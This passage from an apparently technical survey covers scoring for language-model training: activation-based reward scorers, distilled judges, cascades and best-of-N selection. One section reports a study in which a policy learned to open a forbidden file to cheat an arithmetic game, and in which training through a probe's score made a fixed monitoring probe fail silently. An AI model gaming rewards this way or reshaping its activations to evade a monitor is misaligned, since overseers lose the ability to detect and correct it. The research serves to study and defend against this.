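|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 57.5% | 89.0% | 72.8% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| EurusRM-7B, fine-tuned for these tasks | 51.1% | 88.4% | 67.9% | 63.7% | 77.8% |
| Skywork 8B, not fine-tuned | 52.9% | 85.4% | 70.2% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

The second row is the fairer comparison because SWIFT also learned from the same language models' solutions to the same kinds of questions. SWIFT leads by 0.6 to 8 points in that row.

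SWIFT was orders of magnitude faster than the reward models, needing about 0.5 million operations per token compared with 16 billion for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. This count leaves out producing the activations, which adds no computation only if the scoring system can read them during generation. Saving them all would take 135 megabytes for a 500-token response. But R is a ratio of two sums, so an engine could add each token's contribution to two running totals and immediately discard the activations. Using only four of the 33 layers worked almost as well, averaging 74.5% instead of 74.6% on the three mathematics datasets.

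Developers who can only use a model through a company's interface usually can't see its activations. Some companies reveal the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, and a version of SWIFT trained on those scores reached 52.8% on MATH, about the same as Skywork. Each language model also needs its own readout. The tests covered reasoning, code and common sense, where every question had a known answer, so they don't show whether SWIFT could score tone or helpfulness. Guo and colleagues also used SWIFT only to choose among finished responses, not in reinforcement learning, where the activations would change with every update.

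### Can training distort the activations?

When the reward comes from the policy's own activations, training might change those activations so that the score improves while the behaviour stays the same. This is more likely if the developer lets gradients flow through the score, because the optimiser can then improve the score of a fixed text by shifting the activations that text produces. An ordinary policy update treats the score as a fixed number and uses it to make the text more or less likely. It doesn't directly train the activations to improve the score, though they still drift as the weights change.

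In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which the prompt told the model not to open a file containing the target number. Under ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then lowered the reward by the score of a probe that detected the forbidden action. This nearly eliminated the cheating, and the policy solved 96–98% of the games honestly.

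Before training, the probe separated forbidden from permitted actions with 98% accuracy. After 150 updates with gradients flowing through the score, its accuracy fell to 57%, not much better than chance. Without those gradients, it stayed at 87–90%. A newly trained probe reached 97–98% in every case, so the information was still there, but in a form the old probe could no longer detect. If a run relies on a single fixed probe, its monitor could therefore stop working without any visible change in behaviour.

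Reading the activations of a frozen copy of the starting model prevents this distortion, because training can't change the copy. The copy has to process every response, which takes as long as running a reward model of the same size. If the run uses a KL penalty, though, the reference model already processes every response.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-3-12B to retract or correct its own false claims. The reward combined the base model's own ratings of clarity and relevance with scores from probes that read the activations of a frozen copy of the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the probes' training examples. Computing rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,818, while using Gemini throughout would have cost an estimated $344,064. The complete system, which also flags doubtful claims and picks the best of 32 corrections, reduced false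 claims by 58%, but only 10 points of that came from the policy making fewer false claims. After training, the probes worked as well on the policy's own activations as on the frozen copy's.

A policy might still learn to write text that produces misleading activations in a frozen model, just as it can learn to exploit a frozen reward model. This risk is hypothetical so far. Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of it, but they consider it plausible with more optimisation.

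### Distilling a judge into a smaller scorer

Gemini's role in that experiment is an example of *distillation*, in which an expensive judge labels a limited set of responses and a smaller scorer learns to predict its labels. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much distillation saves in a full training run. They based rewards on *rubrics*, lists of criteria written for each science question. GPT-4o checked 500 responses against 3,766 criteria for about $2.43. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the activations of a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict GPT-4o's verdicts, and used the probe's predictions as the reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy. For comparison, they trained the same policy with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts.

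| Reward | Total judge time | Length of run | Final rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 0.232 |
| Distilled probe, 1.7B | 2.3 hours | 8.9 hours | 0.643 |
| Written verdicts, 8B | 25.0 hours | 11.2 hours | 0.594 |

The probe cut judge time by a factor of 10.7 but shortened the run by only 21%, because many judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of the training took as long as before.

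The difference in quality is less certain. GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and graded the final policies, which gives the probe an advantage over a judge that wasn't trained on GPT-4o's labels. People preferred the probe-trained policy's responses to the starting policy's in 72 of 100 cases, but they didn't compare the two trained policies. Xie and colleagues also didn't train a policy using GPT-4o directly as the reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much quality is lost by distilling GPT-4o's judgments into a probe.

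Larger probes were more accurate on fixed responses but trained worse policies, with scores of 0.588 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.506 for an 8-billion-parameter one. They gave many responses nearly the same extreme score, which left GRPO little variance within a group to learn from. This fits the earlier finding that accuracy alone doesn't make a good reward model.

Distillation can quickly pay for itself when each call to the teacher costs money. *How2Everything* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge of how-to instructions, trained on 73,000 verdicts by GPT-5. At the paper's price of about $15 per 7,000 examples, those verdicts would cost about $156. Calling GPT-5 directly to score 768 responses per step would cost as much after 95 steps, not counting the compute to train and run the small judge. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of examples and with the majority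 of human raters on 80.5%.

*RM-Distiller* (2026) uses the teacher's scores to capture how strongly the teacher prefers one response over another. If the teacher gives the first response a probability p of being better, training a reward model on that probability pushes the difference between its scores for the two responses towards log(p/(1 − p)). That difference is 0.2 for p = 0.55 and 2.9 for p = 0.95, whereas a label that records only the winner treats both pairs as equally clear wins.

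Another way to save money is to have a language model write programs that judge responses. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), 80 such programs labelled 20,000 pairs at about a fiftieth of GPT-4's price. Reward models trained on these labels scored about 4 points higher on RewardBench than those trained on GPT-4's labels. RewardBench measures accuracy on pairs, however, not the quality of a trained policy.

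### Sending doubtful pairs to a judge

A distilled scorer is weakest on cases unlike its training examples. Cheaper judges can also lose much more accuracy on hard cases than they do overall. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judging agents that operate computers, reports that a 42-fold price cut lowered overall accuracy by only about 3 points. On the hard cases, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time, while the best judge costing under $3 was right 57.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 for one pass through the full benchmark. If a system could recognise the hard cases, it would make sense to pay for the expensive judge only on those.

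Xu and colleagues do this with a pairwise model that also estimates its own uncertainty. They chose a pairwise model because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so differences between two models' scores can be meaningless. For example, if one reward model gives two responses 3 and 1 and another gives them 13 and 11, the scores differ by 10 on each response, but the first response is ahead by 2 in both cases.

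They trained the model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 6,766 human preference pairs. For each new pair, it computes an uncertainty

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ),

where φ is a list of features of the pair, λ is a fixed scale, and Σ records which combinations of features the training data covered poorly. A familiar pair has a u close to 1, and an unfamiliar one has a higher u. The measure deliberately ignores how close the two responses are in quality. A judge can't do much about a near-tie, but it may well have better judgement about an unfamiliar kind of text.

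When u exceeds a threshold, the system asks DeepSeek-R1 which response is better, or whether they tie. A win counts as a fixed, large difference in reward and a tie as 0. RLOO needs only these differences, because a response's advantage is its average difference from the others in the group. One verdict can have a large effect on the update. Suppose a response's differences in reward from the other three are 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, for an advantage of 0.4. If the judge reverses the last comparison and a win counts as 2.9, the advantage rises to 1.43.

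The table shows results on RewardBench, compared with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | 0% | 9.2% | 24.1% | 42.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.6% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| Accuracy, random pairs | 87.3% | 87.5% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 92.3% |
| Time, most uncertain pairs | 107 s | 245 s | 540 s | 609 s | 1,113 s |
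| Time, random pairs | 107 s | 208 s | 361 s | 541 s | 1,113 s |

Sending 42.5% of the pairs to the judge captured 86% of its advantage and took 55% as long as sending them all. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, so the number of calls understates the time required. Even so, routing by uncertainty reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing reached only 88.2% in 361 seconds.

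The gains in training were much smaller. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLOO on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. The judge compared 18.3% of the pairs in the uncertainty run and 17.5% in the random run.

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| No routing | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
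| Random pairs sent to the judge | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |
| Most uncertain pairs sent | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |

On Arena-Hard, routing by uncertainty added 1.7 points to the 3.6 gained without a judge, and it beat random routing by 1.3 points. Both differences are well within the margin of error for Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, which is 5 to 6 points. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge lowered the score to 26.5%, which also suggests a lot of noise, since a better judge is unlikely to make the policy worse. Still, routing by uncertainty beat random routing on Arena-Hard at all three thresholds. The benefit is probably real but small, and a repeat with several runs per setting could confirm it.

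That benefit required 21,363 judge calls. At the benchmark tests' rate of 200 requests a minute, these would take 1.8 hours, compared with nearly 10 hours for judging every pair. No run sent every pair to the judge, so it isn't clear how much improvement was possible.

A developer could also improve the judge before adding a router. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) found that passing doubtful cases to a stronger model raised accuracy on RewardBench 2. Adding task-specific criteria to the prompt and averaging several scores raised accuracy more and cost less, reaching as much as 85.8%, 13.5 points above the plain judge.

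### When the cheap scorer and the judge make the same mistakes

A *cascade*, such as the one Xu and his co-authors built, can fail on a pair in two ways. The low-compute scorer may be confident but wrong, so the pair never reaches the judge, or the pair may reach the judge and the judge may make the same mistake.

Suppose a low-compute scorer compares 1,000 pairs. It has high confidence on 700 of them and gets 70 wrong. It has low confidence on the other 300 and gets 130 wrong, so its overall accuracy is 80%. The cascade sends the 300 low-confidence pairs to a judge and keeps the scorer's answers on the rest, including the 70 errors. If the judge gets 30 of its pairs wrong, the cascade makes 100 errors in total and reaches 90% accuracy. If the judge repeats most of the scorer's mistakes and gets 90 wrong, the cascade reaches only 84%.

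A cascade can be more accurate than its judge alone, but only when the scorer is both confident and right on pairs the judge would get wrong. In the chat part of RewardBench, for example, the pairwise model scored 95.8%, DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.5%, and the two combined scored up to 98.3%.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found much more overlap in errors. They compared three fast LLM judges with two *decision models*, which output a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The test covered 5,003 judgements from seven benchmarks with human labels. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long. Yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, so a decision model could often simply replace the LLM judge.

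A decision model was much less useful when paired with an LLM judge. The researchers checked three LLM judges' answers on 84 of the most confident errors made by a decision model called Jev. An LLM judge had given the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the other model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive LLM judges mostly repeated the errors too. Some of these may not be plain mistakes, since the human raters had instructions that the judges weren't given, but a cascade can't correct those shared disagreements with the raters either.

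As a result, cascades with the fast judges gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. But with Jev as the first stage, a cascade matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost on seven of nine test sets. Rao and Callison-Burch did not train a policy with any of these scorers.

A scorer's confidence can also become less accurate during training as the responses change. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted their scorer's probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers to problems of mixed difficulty. Training with this scorer on an ordinary set of mathematics problems raised the policy's accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training with the answer key. But on problems that the policy mostly failed, the scorer gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct when only 17% were. A router using those probabilities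 would have sent too few wrong answers to the judge. Adjusting the probabilities again on about a hundred hard examples might fix this, but the researchers have not yet tried it in training.

The policy may also learn to produce responses that the lightweight scorer confidently overrates, since a cascade never sends those to the judge. None of these studies tests this, but it follows from how overoptimisation works. The regular check suggested for frozen reward models would help here too, if the labelled pairs were ones the scorer was confident about. People should label them, because the judge would miss the errors it shares with the scorer.

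## Using the reward when the model answers

A developer can use a reward model without training the policy, through *best-of-N* sampling. For each answer, the policy generates N responses, the reward model scores all of them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

When the chip serves only one user, generating and scoring 16 responses takes only slightly longer than generating one. On the example chip, one 500-token response takes 2.5 seconds. Sixteen responses of that length take the same time, because they share each reading of the weights, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores them in another 0.3 seconds. On a busy server, though, the 15 extra responses take up slots that 15 other users could have had.

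### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Give each response a quantile u, the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower. For an ordinary response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Picking the best of N multiplies the probability of a response at quantile u by N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence from the starting policy is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses that best-of-N returns, which comes to

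log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 16, this is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. It is exact in the limit where the policy never produces the same response twice. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 16 is at most 0.0005. The error can be large for short answers. If the policy outputs "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the KL cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 at N = 16 and keeps growing with N.

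Beirami and colleagues also showed that best-of-N gets a higher reward-model score than a single response from the starting policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time. The table also lists the expected best score if scores follow a normal distribution.

| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible win rate, by the reward model | 50% | 80% | 94.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Best score, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
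| KL, upper bound | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 4.55 |

The first 15 extra responses add 44 points to the win rate, and the next 240 add less than 6. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) proved in *AdaBoN* that, for any distribution of scores with a finite mean, each further response adds no more to the expected best score than the one before.

### Training once or paying for every answer

Let T be the cost of a training run and g the cost of sampling and scoring one response. A trained policy needs only one response per query, so it saves about (N − 1)g each time. If both approaches give equally good answers, training pays for itself after roughly

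T / ((N − 1)g) queries.

On the example chip, 1,000 training steps without a critic take 16,400 seconds. When the chip generates 125 responses at once, each one takes 0.02 seconds of chip time to generate and another 0.02 to score. Training therefore saves chip time overall after about 27,000 queries with N = 16, or 137,000 with N = 4. A fast scorer such as SWIFT would roughly double these query counts. A popular assistant passes either count quickly, but a specialised tool inside one company may never do so.

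The condition of equal quality is harder to meet than it looks, because it requires finding the N at which best-of-N matches the trained policy. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports that competing with the best training methods may take an N between 1,000 and 60,000. At N = 1,000, training takes less total compute after only 410 queries. A developer who wants only the modest improvement from N = 4 may not need a full training run.

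Reinforcement learning and best-of-N can also differ when they reach the same reward. In the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N for a similar gain, so it had more opportunity to change behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. A developer who replaces the reward model also has to spend T on training again, whereas best-of-N can use the new one immediately. If the reward model is replaced every month, the trained policy has to save at least T of compute within a month to justify the training.

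A developer can also combine training with sampling. Sampling several responses from a trained policy still helps, but raising N to large values adds less than it does for a base model. Sun and colleagues compared best-of-3,840 with best-of-120, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Best-of-3,840 had a length-controlled win rate of 77% for Mistral-7B, a base model, but only 54% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training.

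### Why a larger N can give worse answers

Best-of-N maximises a proxy reward, so it can overoptimise just as training can. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example from grade-school mathematics, with answers from Qwen3.5-4B and a learned reward model called OASST. Best-of-256 was 1.5 points less accurate than a single response, and no tested value of N did better than N = 1.

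Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain this in terms of *coverage*, which describes how readily the starting policy writes the responses of some better policy. They define it as

C = average of π_better(y)/π_start(y) over the better policy's responses.

C is 20 if the better policy picks from the best 5% of what the starting policy writes, and very large if it writes things that the starting policy almost never would.

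Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's responses. If rewards are between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of the better policy by at most about C/N + ε√N, ignoring constants and logarithms. The table uses C = 20 and ε = 0.01.

| N | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few good candidates, C/N | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Reward model's errors, ε√N | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
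| Total | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

The errors grow with N because the reward model can be accurate on average but badly wrong about rare responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a flaw that raises its score by 0.3. This adds only 0.00009 to the mean squared error, so ε can still be 0.01. Such a response appears among the candidates for 1.6% of prompts with best-of-16 and 98% with best-of-4,096.

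The square root comes from best-of-N's own coverage coefficient. The reward model's average error on any policy's responses is at most ε times the square root of that policy's coefficient. A bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) implies that best-of-N's coefficient is at most N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2, so the upper bound on the error grows with √N.

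### The pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that limits how much more likely any response can become:

1. Sample N responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals β, a setting that the developer chooses.
3. Go through sampled responses and accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, score − λ). Return the first one accepted.

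If four responses score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and β is 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, and the last three responses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 above it. The algorithm returns them with probabilities of 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%, while best-of-N would always return the last. With β = 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.7 and the algorithm, like best-of-N, always returns the last response.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the algorithm can make a response at most about 1/β times as likely as before, whatever N is. With β = 0.1, the share of flawed responses in the earlier example can rise from one in 1,000 to at most about one in 90.

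The main theorem is that, with the right β and enough samples, the algorithm falls short of the better policy by at most a constant times ε√C. No method that only samples responses and scores them can improve on that rate in the worst case. For a fixed β, the guarantee still holds as N grows. Best-of-N can't match this guarantee in general, even with an ideal N, though it comes close when the better policy makes no single response vastly more likely. But the ideal β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know.

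The experiments used four learned reward models on questions with known answers. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over a single response from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. It lists the pessimistic algorithm first and best-of-8,192 second.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU, maths and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
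| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO, 7B | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic algorithm clearly prevented the loss on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, but many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison favours pessimism because the researchers used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N might have done as well, and their theory predicts this for answers that are simply right or wrong.

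### Stopping weak candidates early

Much of the compute in best-of-N goes into finishing responses too poor to be selected. *Speculative rejection*, a 2024 method from Sun and colleagues, starts with far more responses than the chip has memory to finish, perhaps 5,000. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished responses. The system drops the lowest-scoring fraction, for example half, and continues the rest until memory fills up again.

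In one example with 1,000 responses, dropping those that scored lower than the eventual winner at 256 tokens would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without changing the answer. A real system has to estimate the cutoff, because the winner isn't known in advance. With Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, ordinary best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach the reward that speculative rejection reached on one.

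| Length-controlled win rate over best-of-120 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3,840 | 77.2% | 57.9% | 54.0% |
| Speculative rejection | 73.3% | 77.9% | 58.8% |

The 20-point lead on Llama-3-8B is suspicious, since a shortcut to best-of-N shouldn't be so much better than best-of-N. The baseline also generated text with a standard library function, while speculative rejection ran on its own efficient program, so some of the saving may come from the software.

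Early rejection introduces a new error because the reward model scores unfinished responses but was trained on complete ones. An answer that opens with a dull but necessary clarification may score badly until it reaches its main content, so early rejection favours responses that start well. Sun and colleagues suggest training the reward model to predict the final score from an unfinished response.

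*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) later applied early stopping to *beam search*, which keeps several partial solutions and repeatedly extends the best ones. It used a *process reward model*, which scores individual steps, on math problems. The first third of the text was enough for a stable ranking. With four candidates, accuracy rose by up to 3.5% for a Qwen model but by at most 0.3% for a Llama model.

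*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) prunes more cautiously. Suppose the search keeps the best k candidates after each step. To avoid idle time, the system lets candidates start the next step before it has scored all the others. Once k others have scored higher on that step, a candidate can't be kept, so the system drops it. This saves less than guessing, but it doesn't change which candidates the search keeps.

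### Choosing N for each prompt

Some prompts need only one response and others benefit from dozens. If a policy answers a question correctly with probability p, and a checker can recognise a correct answer, after k responses the next one adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of success. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple method that always generates the next response for the question where it would add the most.

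Given 12 responses to divide among three questions with success rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05, this method assigns them 2, 6 and 4 responses. It solves 2.06 questions on average, compared with 1.95 when each question gets four responses. The method relies on good estimates of the success rates.

AdaBoN, from Raman and colleagues, adapts this idea to learned rewards. For five prompts and a total budget of 600 responses, or 120 per prompt, it first generates 90 responses per prompt and estimates each prompt's distribution of scores. It then gives the remaining 150 to the prompts where it expects the best score to rise most. In a typical batch, AdaBoN beat an equal split in 54–62% of trials, and it was competitive with equal splits that used 20% more responses. But the paper measured success with the same reward that chose the responses. The extra responses may also go to prompts whose scores vary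 only because the reward model is noisy.

AdaBoN needs several prompts at once to share a budget. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, handle a single user's prompt and count the wait as a cost too. Their system generates one batch, measures how long it took and decides whether to generate a second. If the best response so far is at quantile u, another M responses raise the expected quantile by

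(1 − u) − (1 − u^(M+1))/(M + 1).

For u = 0.9 and M = 8, the gain is 0.032. Suppose the developer sets a penalty of 0.001 for each response and 0.01 for each second. If the second batch is expected to take 2 seconds, the total penalty is 0.028, which is less than the gain, so the batch is worthwhile. If the server is busy and the batch is expected to take 4 seconds, the penalty rises to 0.048 and the system stops. In simulations on a preference benchmark, the method matched best-of-N's reward with a lower combined penalty. The system has to estimate u from a few scores, so it may stop too soon on an unusual prompt.

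All these rules stop when another response would add too little reward. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, instead stop when another response is likely to do harm. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. With few samples, a correct answer usually wins. With many, the highest score eventually comes from a wrong one. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, the crossover is at roughly

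N* = exp((μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_correct)²)).

For means 1 point apart and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, N* is about 23. Lowering the second standard deviation to 1.2 raises N* to about 270,000, so a small change in the reward model can determine whether overoptimisation ever matters.

The system doesn't know which answers are correct, so it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treats the higher one as the scores of correct answers. Once it has at least 32 responses, it stops sampling if the lower distribution has the wider spread and the number of responses has passed the estimated N*. With a reward model that was especially prone to the problem, this improved accuracy and saved samples on the affected mathematics and code questions, but it didn't improve accuracy on the others. Chat responses rarely divide into right and wrong, so the two-group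 assumption may not suit them.

### Guiding the response as it develops

*Reward-guided decoding* chooses between candidates during generation. In the *blockwise* form, the policy writes several versions of the next short block, a scorer picks the best, and the policy continues from it. Beirami and colleagues note that this generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and KL to best-of-n with about a tenth as many samples. For a 500-token response, choosing among 4 versions of each block requires generating 2,000 tokens, compared with 20,000 for best-of-40.

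The scorer can be much smaller than the policy. If a 0.6-billion-parameter scorer keeps its own cache and processes each new block once, it adds about 8% to the computation needed to generate text with an 8-billion-parameter policy. Generation still has to pause for scoring after every block, so responses take longer.

A small scorer's mistakes can accumulate, because the policy can't replace a badly chosen block later. The upper bound on KL also adds up across blocks. With ten blocks and four versions of each, it is 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 nats, compared with 2.7 for best-of-40.

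Scoring only some steps may be more accurate than scoring all of them. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) reports that a system that checked every intermediate step on MATH500 reached 45.0% accuracy with 64 scorer calls per problem. Choosing which steps to check raised accuracy to 51.8% and reduced the calls to 54.

### More samples or better scoring

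A fixed budget can go toward generating more responses or scoring each one more carefully. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats these as separate budgets, since some selection methods compare every pair of the N responses, so the number of calls grows with N². Iyengar (2026) works out how to divide the budget between them in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*

Let p be the chance that a response is correct, τ the chance that the scorer accepts a correct response, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system returns a random accepted response, its chance of success is

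(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

More samples bring the second factor closer to 1, but the probability of success can never exceed a/s, the share of accepted responses that are correct. Suppose p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, and a judge call takes as much compute as generating a response. The table compares one judge call per response with a majority vote of three calls, assuming that the judge's errors are independent.

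| Budget | One call per response | Three calls per response |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 responses, 58% | 2 responses, 48% |
| 16 | 8 responses, 65% | 4 responses, 67% |
| 32 | 16 responses, 66% | 8 responses, 78% |

With a small compute budget, it is better to generate more responses, but with a large one, extra responses barely improve the answer and better scoring improves it a lot.

Real judges often make the same errors, which weakens the case for asking several. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight LLM judges. On MATH-500, using the majority vote of nine calls instead of a single call changed success by −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the majority vote added 1.2 points with 4 responses and 4.8 points with 64.

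His planner, SPLIT, estimates these quantities from a small set of labelled examples and then chooses the division. Across mathematics, science and code, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. The estimates need updating when the policy changes, because for 16 of 19 reward models, a stronger policy's wrong answers passed a fixed score threshold more often than a weaker policy's did. For chat, a developer would first have to collect human judgements to use in place of the known answers.

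### Distilling best-of-N into the policy

A developer can train the policy to imitate the results of best-of-N, which avoids generating N responses for every answer. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) sets the training target by multiplying the probability of a response at reward quantile u by N·u^(N−1). For N = 16, a response at quantile 0.95 should become 7.4 times as likely, and a median one about 2,000 times less likely. Training toward this target is equivalent to standard reinforcement learning with log u as the reward and a KL penalty of β = 1/(N − 1). The target depends only on how responses rank, so rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change it.

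Training combines imitating best-of-N's choices with a policy gradient that uses the estimated quantiles. On summarisation with a learned reward, the combination matched best-of-N's distribution better than either part alone. With Google's Gemma models, it gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than standard reinforcement learning.

The trained policy generates only one response per query and needs no reward model, but estimating the quantiles introduces error. To estimate a response's quantile, the system samples responses, 16 in the summarisation tests, and counts how many score no higher than that response. If it estimates 0.90 for a response that is really at 0.95, the target falls from 7.4 to 3.3, and a larger N magnifies such errors.

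Sessa and colleagues avoid needing a large N in any one round by distilling best-of-2 repeatedly, each time starting from the latest policy. If every round distils perfectly, four rounds equal best-of-16 and ten equal best-of-1,024. However, repeating rounds also makes it easy to keep training past the peak of the gold reward.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of training only makes the policy as good as best-of-N from the starting policy. It describes an alternative that still uses best-of-N to answer users, and trains the policy for this use by rewarding it for the response that best-of-N selects. This requires compute both for training and for generating N responses per query. However, the training reward can differ from the score used to select the response, so the policy can learn to avoid bad responses that this score rates too highly.
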